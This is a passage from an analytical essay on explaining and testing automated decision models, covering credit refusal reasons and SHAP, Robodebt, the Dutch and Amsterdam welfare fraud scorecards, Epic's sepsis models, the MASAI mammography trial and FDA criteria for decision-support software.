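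If the lender instead compares the refused applicant with the one who just qualified, the external estimate gets 11 points and credit use gets 3. The letter would then name the external estimate as the main reason instead of credit use, even though the model and the refused applicant are the same.

The scorecard had the same ambiguity, so complexity did not cause it. For a score that adds up points, the order of swapping makes no difference, and each factor's Shapley value is the gap between the applicant's points and the average points for that factor. The method in the CFPB's commentary is therefore a special case of SHAP.

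The boosted model adds a difficulty because its inputs interact. Starting from the average applicant, the two changes raise the risk by 4 and 16 points separately but by 24 together. The extra 4 points can't be attributed to either input alone. Shapley values split them equally, which is a reasonable convention, but another method could split them differently without being wrong.

The main reason on the list may also be a poor guide to what the applicant should change. In the second comparison, the external estimate is by far the larger factor, but raising it to 80 would leave her risk at 46%, too high for approval. Cutting her credit use to 30% would lower her risk to 38%, and the lender would approve her. The lender can work this out exactly by running the model again. For an opaque model, the kind of explanation the European judges suggested is therefore easier to produce than a ranked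 list of reasons. With many inputs, the lender still has to decide which changes are realistic and worth mentioning.

### How closely explanations match the model

SHAP is one of several explanation methods, and they often disagree about which inputs drove a prediction, according to earlier work cited in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, September 2026). The paper tests how much of a model each method captures. Selbæk and Hammer reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it.

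They used 13 real datasets and four types of opaque model, including gradient boosting and neural networks. For each method they drew one curve per input, showing how the input's effect changes with its value. They then added up the curves to predict the model's output on cases that neither the model nor the explanation had used. The scores below show how much of the variation in the model's predictions the curves reproduced. A perfect copy would score 1, and always guessing the average would score about 0.

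| Method | How it measures an input's effect | Curves as given | Curves rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Averages over orders of swapping | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| Accumulated local effects | Adds up small changes within narrow ranges | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | Sets the input to one value for everyone and averages the predictions | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | Fits a simple linear model around each case | 0.540 | 0.762 |

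For the last column, Selbæk and Hammer stretched or shrank each curve to fit the model better. This closed much of the gap, so the methods differed more in the size of the effects they estimated than in their shape. LIME's estimates in particular had been too small. But size matters in a refusal letter because the lender uses it to rank the reasons.

To check that the scores depended on the explanations, the researchers also shuffled the values along each curve. SHAP's score then fell to −0.416, worse than guessing the average.

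SHAP's lead may not hold everywhere, since it did slightly worse than partial dependence on artificial data with unrelated inputs. Related inputs are a problem because some methods evaluate the model on combinations that hardly ever occur. A lender could easily run into this, since someone who uses most of her available credit will seldom have an excellent external estimate. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that the problem is worse for neural networks than for tree-based models, because neural networks' predictions for such combinations can be far too high or too low, but they didn't test this directly.

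The same study has a more encouraging result for opaque models. The researchers checked how well the rebuilt predictors ranked real outcomes on the datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The opaque models had an average AUC of 0.917, and the predictor rebuilt from SHAP had 0.895. An additive model fitted directly to the outcomes, without using any explanation, had 0.900. A plain linear model had 0.883, better than the predictors rebuilt from accumulated local effects (0.870) and LIME (0.845).

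SHAP's curves therefore preserved most of what made the opaque models accurate. They mainly lost the interactions between inputs, which separate curves cannot show. Interactions are also the main thing an opaque model has that an additive model lacks, so if a lender uses an opaque model for its last 0.017 of AUC, these curves do little to explain where that gain comes from.

These results apply only indirectly to refusal letters, because none of the datasets concerned loans and the scores measure curves averaged over many cases, while a letter explains one decision. The researchers excluded one credit dataset because most of its columns had only two possible values, which makes the methods hard to tell apart. An applicant's Shapley values include her share of the interactions and always add up to her own prediction. They can still give a misleading ranking, as the example with two comparison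 applicants shows, but a score of 0.798 does not mean that a fifth of such letters are wrong.

Lenders may find it hard to check their explanations, as the bureau warned in 2022. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations to test whether standard quality measures would detect it. One widely used measure could not reliably distinguish a shuffled explanation from an intact one, and two others scored the damaged version higher. A lender could therefore validate its explanations with an established measure and still send out bad ones.

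### Whether an equal duty is fair

The same duty takes more work to meet with an opaque model. A lender with a scorecard only has to subtract one column of points from another. With a boosted model, it also has to choose an explanation method, decide how to treat interactions and test the results. To answer questions about a refusal months later, it has to keep the exact model it used and, for TabPFN-3, the table of past loans.

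The extra burden of explaining an opaque model's decision depends on what the law requires. Colorado's requirement to show applicants their data is harder to meet when a model has more inputs, but how the model uses them makes little difference. A lender can answer "what if" questions about almost any model by running it again with different inputs. Opaque models are at the greatest disadvantage when lenders must rank the principal reasons for a refusal, as American federal law requires. Even that requirement is modest, since a lender may name up to four factors without explaining any of them.

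It seems fair for lenders to bear this cost. Refused applicants need reasons just as much when the model is opaque, and the lender chose the model. The best objection is that some applicants also benefit from more accurate models. If the cost of explaining refusals led a lender to switch from CatBoost back to logistic regression, the credit benchmark suggests that about 48 additional creditworthy people in every 1,000 applicants would go without a loan.

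That objection is weaker if the lender can also choose an additive model, which it can explain as exactly as a scorecard. On Selbæk and Hammer's datasets, such a model closed about half of the gap between a linear model and the opaque ones, though the credit benchmark did not include one. An additive model can contain thousands of small trees, so it is interactions between inputs, not size, that make a model harder to explain.

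Even an accurate reason may not reveal discrimination, whether the model is simple or complex. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies that lead to unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A letter that gives "rental history" as the reason could be accurate, but the applicant couldn't tell from it whether that input was standing in for her race. To find out, someone would have to compare the lender's decisions across thousands of applicants.

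## Welfare fraud detection in Australia and the Netherlands

People on welfare usually depend on a single government agency, while someone turned down by one bank can try another. Many of these agencies use software to look for recipients they may have overpaid. Three such systems, ranging from a single division to a machine-learning model, help test whether simple systems are safe with light oversight. Australia's Robodebt scheme divided people's yearly income by the number of fortnights in a year. The Dutch tax authority used a scorecard to pick out benefit applications for checking. Amsterdam's Smart Check was the same kind of additive model that Caruana's team used for pneumonia. Robodebt was by far the simplest, and it raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people.

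### Robodebt's arithmetic

Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, calculates benefits fortnight by fortnight, so someone can earn a good wage for part of the year and properly claim benefits for the rest. Robodebt spread people's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had told Centrelink. If the average was too high for the benefit they had received, the software produced a debt notice, as AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) describes.

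An example with invented benefit rates shows what could go wrong. Suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight. Recipients can earn A$150 without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job and claims for the other 13. She correctly reports no income while claiming and receives 13 × A$600 = A$7,800. The averaging method gives:

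average income = (13 × 2,000) / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

recalculated benefit = 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$175 a fortnight

alleged debt = 13 × (600 − 175) = A$5,525

She owes nothing, because she had no income in any fortnight for which she claimed. The method can also miss real overpayments. If a man claims all year and hides earnings of A$300 in every second fortnight, he receives A$975 too much. But his average income is A$150 a fortnight, which he is allowed to earn, so the calculation finds no debt.

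Averaging works for people with steady earnings. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the later Royal Commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that many benefit recipients' earnings aren't steady. Averaging is especially likely to give wrong results for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly A$4,000 per person. In 2019 the Federal Court declared that debt notices based on averaging were invalid. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), the government settled a class action in 2020, wiped all debts based on averaging, and apologised. In September 2025 it agreed to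 pay victims a further A$475 million.

### The checks that failed

According to the legal magazine LSJ, Centrelink seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement. Robodebt made the average sufficient evidence of a debt and left recipients to disprove the debt. The woman in the example would have had to show when she earned her money, perhaps years later. In 2016 Parliament removed a six-year limit on recovering such debts.

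The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. The commission's 57 recommendations indicate which checks had been missing or too weak.

| Stage | What the Commission recommended |
|---|---|
| Proposal | State whether the plan needs a change in the law, and attach any legal advice on that point |
| Legal advice | Finish draft advice within three months, or record why not |
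| Savings forecast | Document the assumptions and data behind it |
| Design | Consult frontline staff and welfare advocates |
| Appeals | Publish important tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials' attention |
| Operation | Let independent experts see the rules and algorithms, and consider creating a body to audit automated decisions |

None of these checks requires knowledge of statistics. Some took place but had little effect. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, and oversight agencies held several inquiries, yet the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

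Robodebt's simplicity did make its error easy to prove. An annual total doesn't show what a person earned in a particular fortnight, and a recipient with payslips could show that her own debt was wrong. A court didn't need source code or a machine learning expert to consider the scheme. Eric Loomis, by contrast, could check the answers that went into his COMPAS score but not the formula.

Robodebt's error was obvious, but it still lasted more than four years. The calculation takes one line, but the decision-making around it was obscure. The Commission's investigation of how the government had adopted and defended the calculation involved 303 hours of hearings, 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

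The scheme's simplicity may also have reduced scrutiny. Officials already used averaging occasionally, so using it on everyone might not have looked like introducing a new model. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* noted that Robodebt was not technically an AI system, and some rules on models and AI exclude simple calculations. But no direct evidence shows that officials checked the scheme less because the arithmetic was easy. The Commission criticised their lack of interest in whether the scheme was legal, a question officials could also neglect with a complicated model.

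Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such failures.

### A Dutch scorecard that caseworkers couldn't see

Dutch parents who work or study can claim back part of their childcare costs, up to 96% if their income is low. The tax authority pays this benefit in advance and calculates the final amount later, so parents may have to repay some of it. From April 2013 to November 2019, the authority used a "risk classification model" to choose which childcare and rent benefit claims its staff should check before payment.

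The Dutch finance ministry's privacy assessment, *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling* (2021), shows that this model was a scorecard built with logistic regression, although Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) called it a black box with a self-learning algorithm. Staff collected past claims that they had judged correct or incorrect, then used software to find which characteristics distinguished the two groups and how many points to give each characteristic. Each month the model scored the claims, and staff checked those with the highest scores.

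The model was therefore similar to the ten-line credit scorecard, but with several dozen risk factors. Some were easy to understand. One factor for rent benefit was whether the stated rent was divisible by ten, probably because a round number suggested that the tenant hadn't copied it from the contract.

According to Amnesty, caseworkers received the selected claims with no information about why the scores were high. Parents who asked what was wrong with their claims often got no answer. A scorecard can easily produce a list of reasons, as lenders' refusal letters show, but the tax authority did not pass one on.

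The scorecard was also hard to study afterwards. Its factors and weights changed as staff added examples, and the factors affected one another. The number of people registered at an address, for instance, affected the score differently depending on how many were children. The Ministry of Finance told parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) that it could not isolate one factor's effect on the scores over the years or recover the factor scores for 2014 from its archive. A reader with one month's scorecard could have learned a good deal about that month's decisions, but poor record-keeping made it hard to reconstruct how the model had worked over time.

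Staff had gathered many of the training examples in a spreadsheet from 2013 onwards. According to the privacy assessment, their origin was not always recorded and their quality varied. Later examples came partly from caseworkers' decisions. If a caseworker rejected a claim because of a minor omission, the model could learn to flag similar families. Arrest records create much the same problem for reoffending scores.

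### What role nationality played

The factors included whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship and the age of their citizen service number, which the authority used to estimate how long they had been in the country. In 2022 the ministry compared the parents whose claims had been checked by staff with all parents who received childcare benefit. The averages below come from the Ministerie van Financiën's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*.

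| | Selected by the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| No Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| Applicant's yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Median age of citizen number | 2 years | 28 years |

These figures imply that the model selected parents without Dutch nationality about six times as often as Dutch parents. They do not show how much of this difference came from the citizenship factor. As a partial explanation, the ministry pointed out that low-income families receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments.

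According to the privacy assessment, staff had dropped citizenship as a factor some years earlier, after tests showed that it did not affect the scores. If so, removing it changed little, because the age of the citizen number could still serve as a proxy for citizenship. A reviewer who only searched the scorecard for the word "nationality" would have missed the proxy. Comparing the selected group with everyone else revealed the disparity.

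The Dutch privacy regulator concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Its chairman said the tax authority had misled investigators several times (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*).

The authority had already stopped running the model in November 2019, but only because it needed the staff for a backlog of complaints. It shut the model down permanently in July 2020 because the model did not comply with EU privacy law. Managers approved a full assessment of the privacy risks in March 2021, almost eight years after the model's first use.

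### Separating the model's harm from the law's

Caseworkers decided the claims that the model selected. Until October 2019, they applied the law very strictly. If a parent had not paid a small part of her own share of the costs, they could cancel the whole benefit and demand it back. A parent who had received €9,000 and left €200 of her share unpaid could owe the full €9,000.

According to Amnesty, officials automatically assumed intent or gross negligence if a parent they had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000. Parents judged this way could not repay in instalments. Some families lost their homes.

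This could happen to a parent whether or not a model had selected her. Officials later tested whether selection by the model led to harsher treatment.

*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) compared 600 childcare claims that the model had selected with 600 that staff had checked only because the amounts were large.

Treatment was similar in both groups. When parents did not fully answer a request for evidence, caseworkers sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases in the model's group and 14 of 197 in the other group. But they more often marked people in the model's group for manual checks of all future claims (233 cases against 186). Excluding claims the researchers had picked because the parents were known victims of the scandal, 146 of 500 people in the model's group and 145 of 500 in the other were officially recognised victims.

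These numbers do not measure how often each route led to harm, because the researchers selected equal numbers of claims with each outcome, such as a cancelled or an increased benefit. The researchers also did not judge whether individual decisions were right. But the study suggests that a one-line rule about large claims exposed parents to much the same treatment as the scorecard did.

The authority used the same kind of model for rent benefit. Officials applied the label of intent or gross negligence in 12% of the childcare claims that the model selected, but in only 0.9% of the rent claims. According to the study, this is probably because debts above a certain amount automatically triggered the label for a time, and childcare debts were larger.

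The model selected more than 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500 are recognised victims. Tens of thousands of parents suffered in the scandal, so the model probably did not select most of them. Some came under suspicion through fraud investigations of childcare providers, which the ministry said in a 2021 letter did not use the model. The ministry later found that a team involved in starting such investigations did receive the risk scores, so the investigations were not completely separate from the model.

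The model exposed some groups to the harsh rules far more often than others. A fairer model would have spread the damage more evenly, but reducing the total damage required milder rules. Official inquiries criticised both the rules and the model. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month. A second inquiry found in 2024 that the state had been "blind to people, blind to justice", according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The inquiry also faulted the model for using statistically irrelevant factors and not correcting for bias.

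### How Amsterdam tested Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted a model that would find more real problems with fewer investigations of welfare applicants, treat vulnerable groups fairly and do better than its caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the result, an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnic background. Investigators reviewed applicants who scored above 0.56 and could ask for their bank statements or visit their homes.

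The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged cases again, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were wrong. The table compares the first version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in four ways.

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
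| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of these measures, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. As with COMPAS, the measures can conflict because the groups have different underlying rates. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones warranted investigation, according to the city's labels, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

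The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then retrained the model on past cases, giving more weight to Western applicants who had warranted investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. This removed most of the gap between the two groups but widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

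Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025) report in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* that the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart, who had advised the city informally for almost two years, was alarmed by the plan to score every applicant. The city also gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documents, and ran the journalists' tests on data that it could not legally share. By contrast, Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

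### Why the city stopped

From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all new applications. The number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. In late November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the model.

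Investigations probably rose because more than half of the training cases warranted investigation, while caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of people. If 70 of 1,000 new applicants warranted investigation and the model made errors at the rates in the table for Dutch applicants, it would correctly flag about 31 people and wrongly flag about 240, so nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong. These are not the pilot's results, but they show how a cut-off that seems reasonable on the training data can fail in use. The city could have raised the cut-off to flag fewer people.

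The reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have corrected for a pattern that was weaker among the new applicants. Chance may also explain some of the change, since a three-month pilot might include few wrongly flagged people in some groups.

Testing seems to have mattered more here than the model's readability, since comparing its flags with the results of investigations exposed the faults. The same comparison would work for a neural network, and it would have worked for Robodebt. If officials had checked a few hundred averaged incomes against payslips before sending any letters, they would have found people like the woman who owed nothing.

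In Amsterdam's pilot, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The city's earlier tests had found that the caseworkers were biased too, and wrongly investigated women more often than men. Shelving Smart Check protected applicants from the model's errors but left the caseworkers' bias in place.

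## Hospital software: a sepsis score, a mammography model and the FDA's test

Hospitals can check their software much as Amsterdam checked Smart Check, by comparing its output with what later happens to patients, but many start using it before they do. A fairly simple sepsis score performed badly after hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it, while a neural network that helps read mammograms did well in a large randomized trial. This is the reverse of what people usually expect of simple and complex models. But American law exempts some medical software from regulation if doctors can review the basis of its advice.

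### A regression that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in a hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis.

Epic Systems, which sells medical records software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It was a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Its inputs included age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. The software calculated a new score for each patient every 15 minutes, and the hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert.

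In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan published an external test of the Epic Sepsis Model covering 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It still sent alerts for 6,971 stays, or 18%. The model caught 33% of the cases, compared with about 18% if the same number of alerts had gone to stays chosen at random.

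Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already recognised most of those cases. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, partly over the choice of alert threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases. The threshold also doesn't affect the AUC, which was only 0.63.

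### Why Epic's own figures were higher

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Singh did not think the company had made a mistake, but the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

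One of the model's inputs made this problem worse. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert after the order gives her little new information. When another Michigan team used only data from before patients received treatment or tests, the model did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024).

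Results elsewhere varied widely. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests had produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

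Reading the model could have helped with one of these faults. A doctor who saw antibiotics on the list of inputs might have asked whether the score just reflected her colleagues' suspicions. But she couldn't have learned from the weights that the AUC at her hospital was 0.63, or that the training data relied on billing codes. The Michigan researchers also criticised vendors' confidential reports on model performance, because no independent reviewer checks them.

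### A more complex replacement

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, so it is harder to interpret than the first, and each hospital system can retrain it on data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the versions fairly, they set each one's alert threshold so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

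| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting, adjusted to each health system |
| AUC in the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of patients with an alert who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 was better in all four systems, and this time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the independent ones. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from complexity, because Epic had also addressed the earlier faults in the model's design and each system had tuned the new version to its own patients. The study did not include a logistic regression with the same improvements, which would be the fair comparison.

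The results may also make version 2 look better than it is. Doctors were already seeing its alerts during the study, and an alert could prompt the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. The researchers think this effect was small, since the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that caught 60% of the other cases would have caught only about 42% of all cases.

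In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the first problem by running version 2 at nine Massachusetts hospitals for more than five months without showing clinicians its scores. Across 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

A model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when a condition is rare. Under the definition that gave 0.89, about 29 of every 1,000 visits involved sepsis. At one threshold, version 2 caught 82% of these, or 24 visits, and wrongly flagged 19% of the rest, or about 187. Nearly nine in ten flags were wrong. Finding one case meant examining about as many patients as with version 1 in Michigan, but version 2 caught 82% of cases instead of 33%. This comparison is rough because the two studies used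 different patients and definitions.

Much of the AUC of 0.89 also came from the easy task of telling patients with sepsis apart from people who went home from the emergency department. Those people made two-thirds of the visits, and few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for a lactic acid test, which often means a doctor suspects sepsis. Version 2 gives more early warning than version 1 did, but it still does best on patients whom doctors also find easy to assess. Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives.

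According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. If regulators supervised models according to their complexity, a hospital would face more scrutiny for switching to version 2, the better model, than for keeping version 1.

### A randomized trial of a mammogram reader

In standard breast cancer screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, but there is a shortage of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether a deep-learning system, a neural network with many layers, could reduce their work without missing more cancers. Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases* describes the design. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.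 In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that early results showed 44% fewer readings and 29% more cancers found. To cut readings by 44%, the software would have to send about 88% of mammograms to one radiologist instead of two. Every 1,000 women would then need 1,120 readings instead of 2,000.

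Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, because some small tumours would never have caused harm. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They include the cancers that radiologists missed.

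The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). That is 12% fewer, or about 82 women compared with 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a set margin, and it did.

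Standard reading caught 73.8% of cancers at screening, and AI-supported reading caught significantly more, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The other figures imply that AI-supported reading caught about 80%. If the 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women under standard reading were 26.2% of the total, screening found about 5.0 per 1,000. AI-supported reading found 29% more, or about 6.4 per 1,000, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, and 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) is about 80%. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms.

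AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared within two years. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. More encouragingly, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that women in the AI group had fewer aggressive and advanced cancers in the following two years.

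The trial tested the network together with radiologists, who still read every mammogram at least once, so it doesn't show that the network could safely work alone. But it did measure what matters in screening, and nobody had to understand how the network calculated its scores to do so.

### London's argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that this is how medicine usually works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors accept such treatments because careful tests show they help patients.

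London adds that plausible explanations have sometimes misled doctors. For many years surgeons removed as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer than those who did not, and researchers stopped the trial early.

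He calls a blanket preference for simpler models in software "a lethal prejudice", because a readable but less accurate model can harm patients by missing diagnoses. He also concludes that readability can create false confidence, since people who can see that a model links two things may assume that one causes the other.

London interprets the asthma error in the pneumonia models differently from Caruana's team. He thinks the models correctly predicted deaths under standard care. His remedy is to establish which decision a model can support, test it on that decision and restrict it to that use, much as regulators approve a drug for particular diseases. This is reasonable, but without a rule they could read, the pneumonia team might not have known they had run the wrong test.

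London wants substantial oversight. Developers would test a system on data from several settings, compare it with current practice in trials that measure patients' health, and keep auditing it afterwards. The first Epic model would have failed these requirements, no matter how easy its formula was to read.

Other philosophers have replied that an accurate system may not improve care, because doctors may ignore advice they can't understand. That is a good objection to relying on accuracy scores such as the AUC, but it is weaker against a trial like MASAI, which measured what happened when radiologists used the system.

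### What a trial does not cover

A better reply is that a drug stays the same after its trial, while software and its inputs can change. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital. A mammography model may be updated, or it may be given images from a new scanner or a different population of women, and the trial result may not hold after any of these changes.

Suppose a clinic's software uses risk scores to send 12% of mammograms to a second radiologist. The clinic buys a scanner that produces images with slightly less contrast, which lowers the scores, and only 6% get a second reading. The clinic could notice this within weeks if it tracked that percentage, but it might need two years if it waited for missed cancers to appear.

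Changes in patients have already caused problems with the sepsis score. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 hospitalisation, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses reported too many of them, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Hospitals also need different alert thresholds. In Wong and colleagues' study, the threshold that caught 60% of cases with version 2 ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients.

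New versions are harder to evaluate because large trials are slow. MASAI's first results appeared in 2023 and its final ones in 2026, and a vendor could release several updates in that time. Repeating a 100,000-woman trial for each update would be impractical. A hospital could instead run the new version on stored mammograms from women whose later diagnoses are known, and check whether it finds at least as many cancers as the version in the trial.

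None of this is specific to complex models, since the model Michigan had to pause was a regression. A readable model can help staff anticipate which changes will matter. For instance, staff who know that a score uses antibiotic orders know to recheck it when the hospital changes its prescribing rules. It is much harder to predict how a new scanner will affect an image network, so the hospital has to test the network.

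### The four criteria in American law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress exempted software that advises health professionals if it meets four criteria. The table follows the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on January 6 and reissued with a small correction on January 29.

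| Criterion | What exempt software must do | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid analysing medical images, signals from test instruments or patterns of repeated measurements | Software that measures a suspected nodule on a scan |
| 2 | Display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or treatment guidelines | Software that analyses the waveform of a heart recording |
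| 3 | Support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement | Software that calculates an insulin dose for a patient to take |
| 4 | Let the professional independently review the basis of the advice, so that she doesn't mainly rely on it | Software that raises an alarm for a possible stroke |

The first two criteria concern the type of data the software analyses. A single blood sugar result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a wearable monitor counts as a pattern, so software that analyses the stream fails the FDA's test.

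For the fourth criterion, the FDA says the developer should describe in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how it works in general, what data it relies on and how well it did in clinical studies. The software should also point out relevant facts about each patient's case, such as missing inputs. The FDA asks for this "regardless of the complexity of the software", lists machine learning among the possible methods, and doesn't require doctors to be able to follow every calculation.

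In one of the agency's examples, a program fails the fourth criterion because its developer discloses too little. The program uses a woman's medical record, including the radiologist's written report on her mammogram, to suggest follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics but doesn't say exactly which information the program uses, whether the test cases were independent of the training cases, or which factors most influenced a suggestion. The developer could supply the first two facts for any model. The third is harder to supply for an opaque model because it would require a post-hoc explanation, which has the same problems here as it does for lenders.

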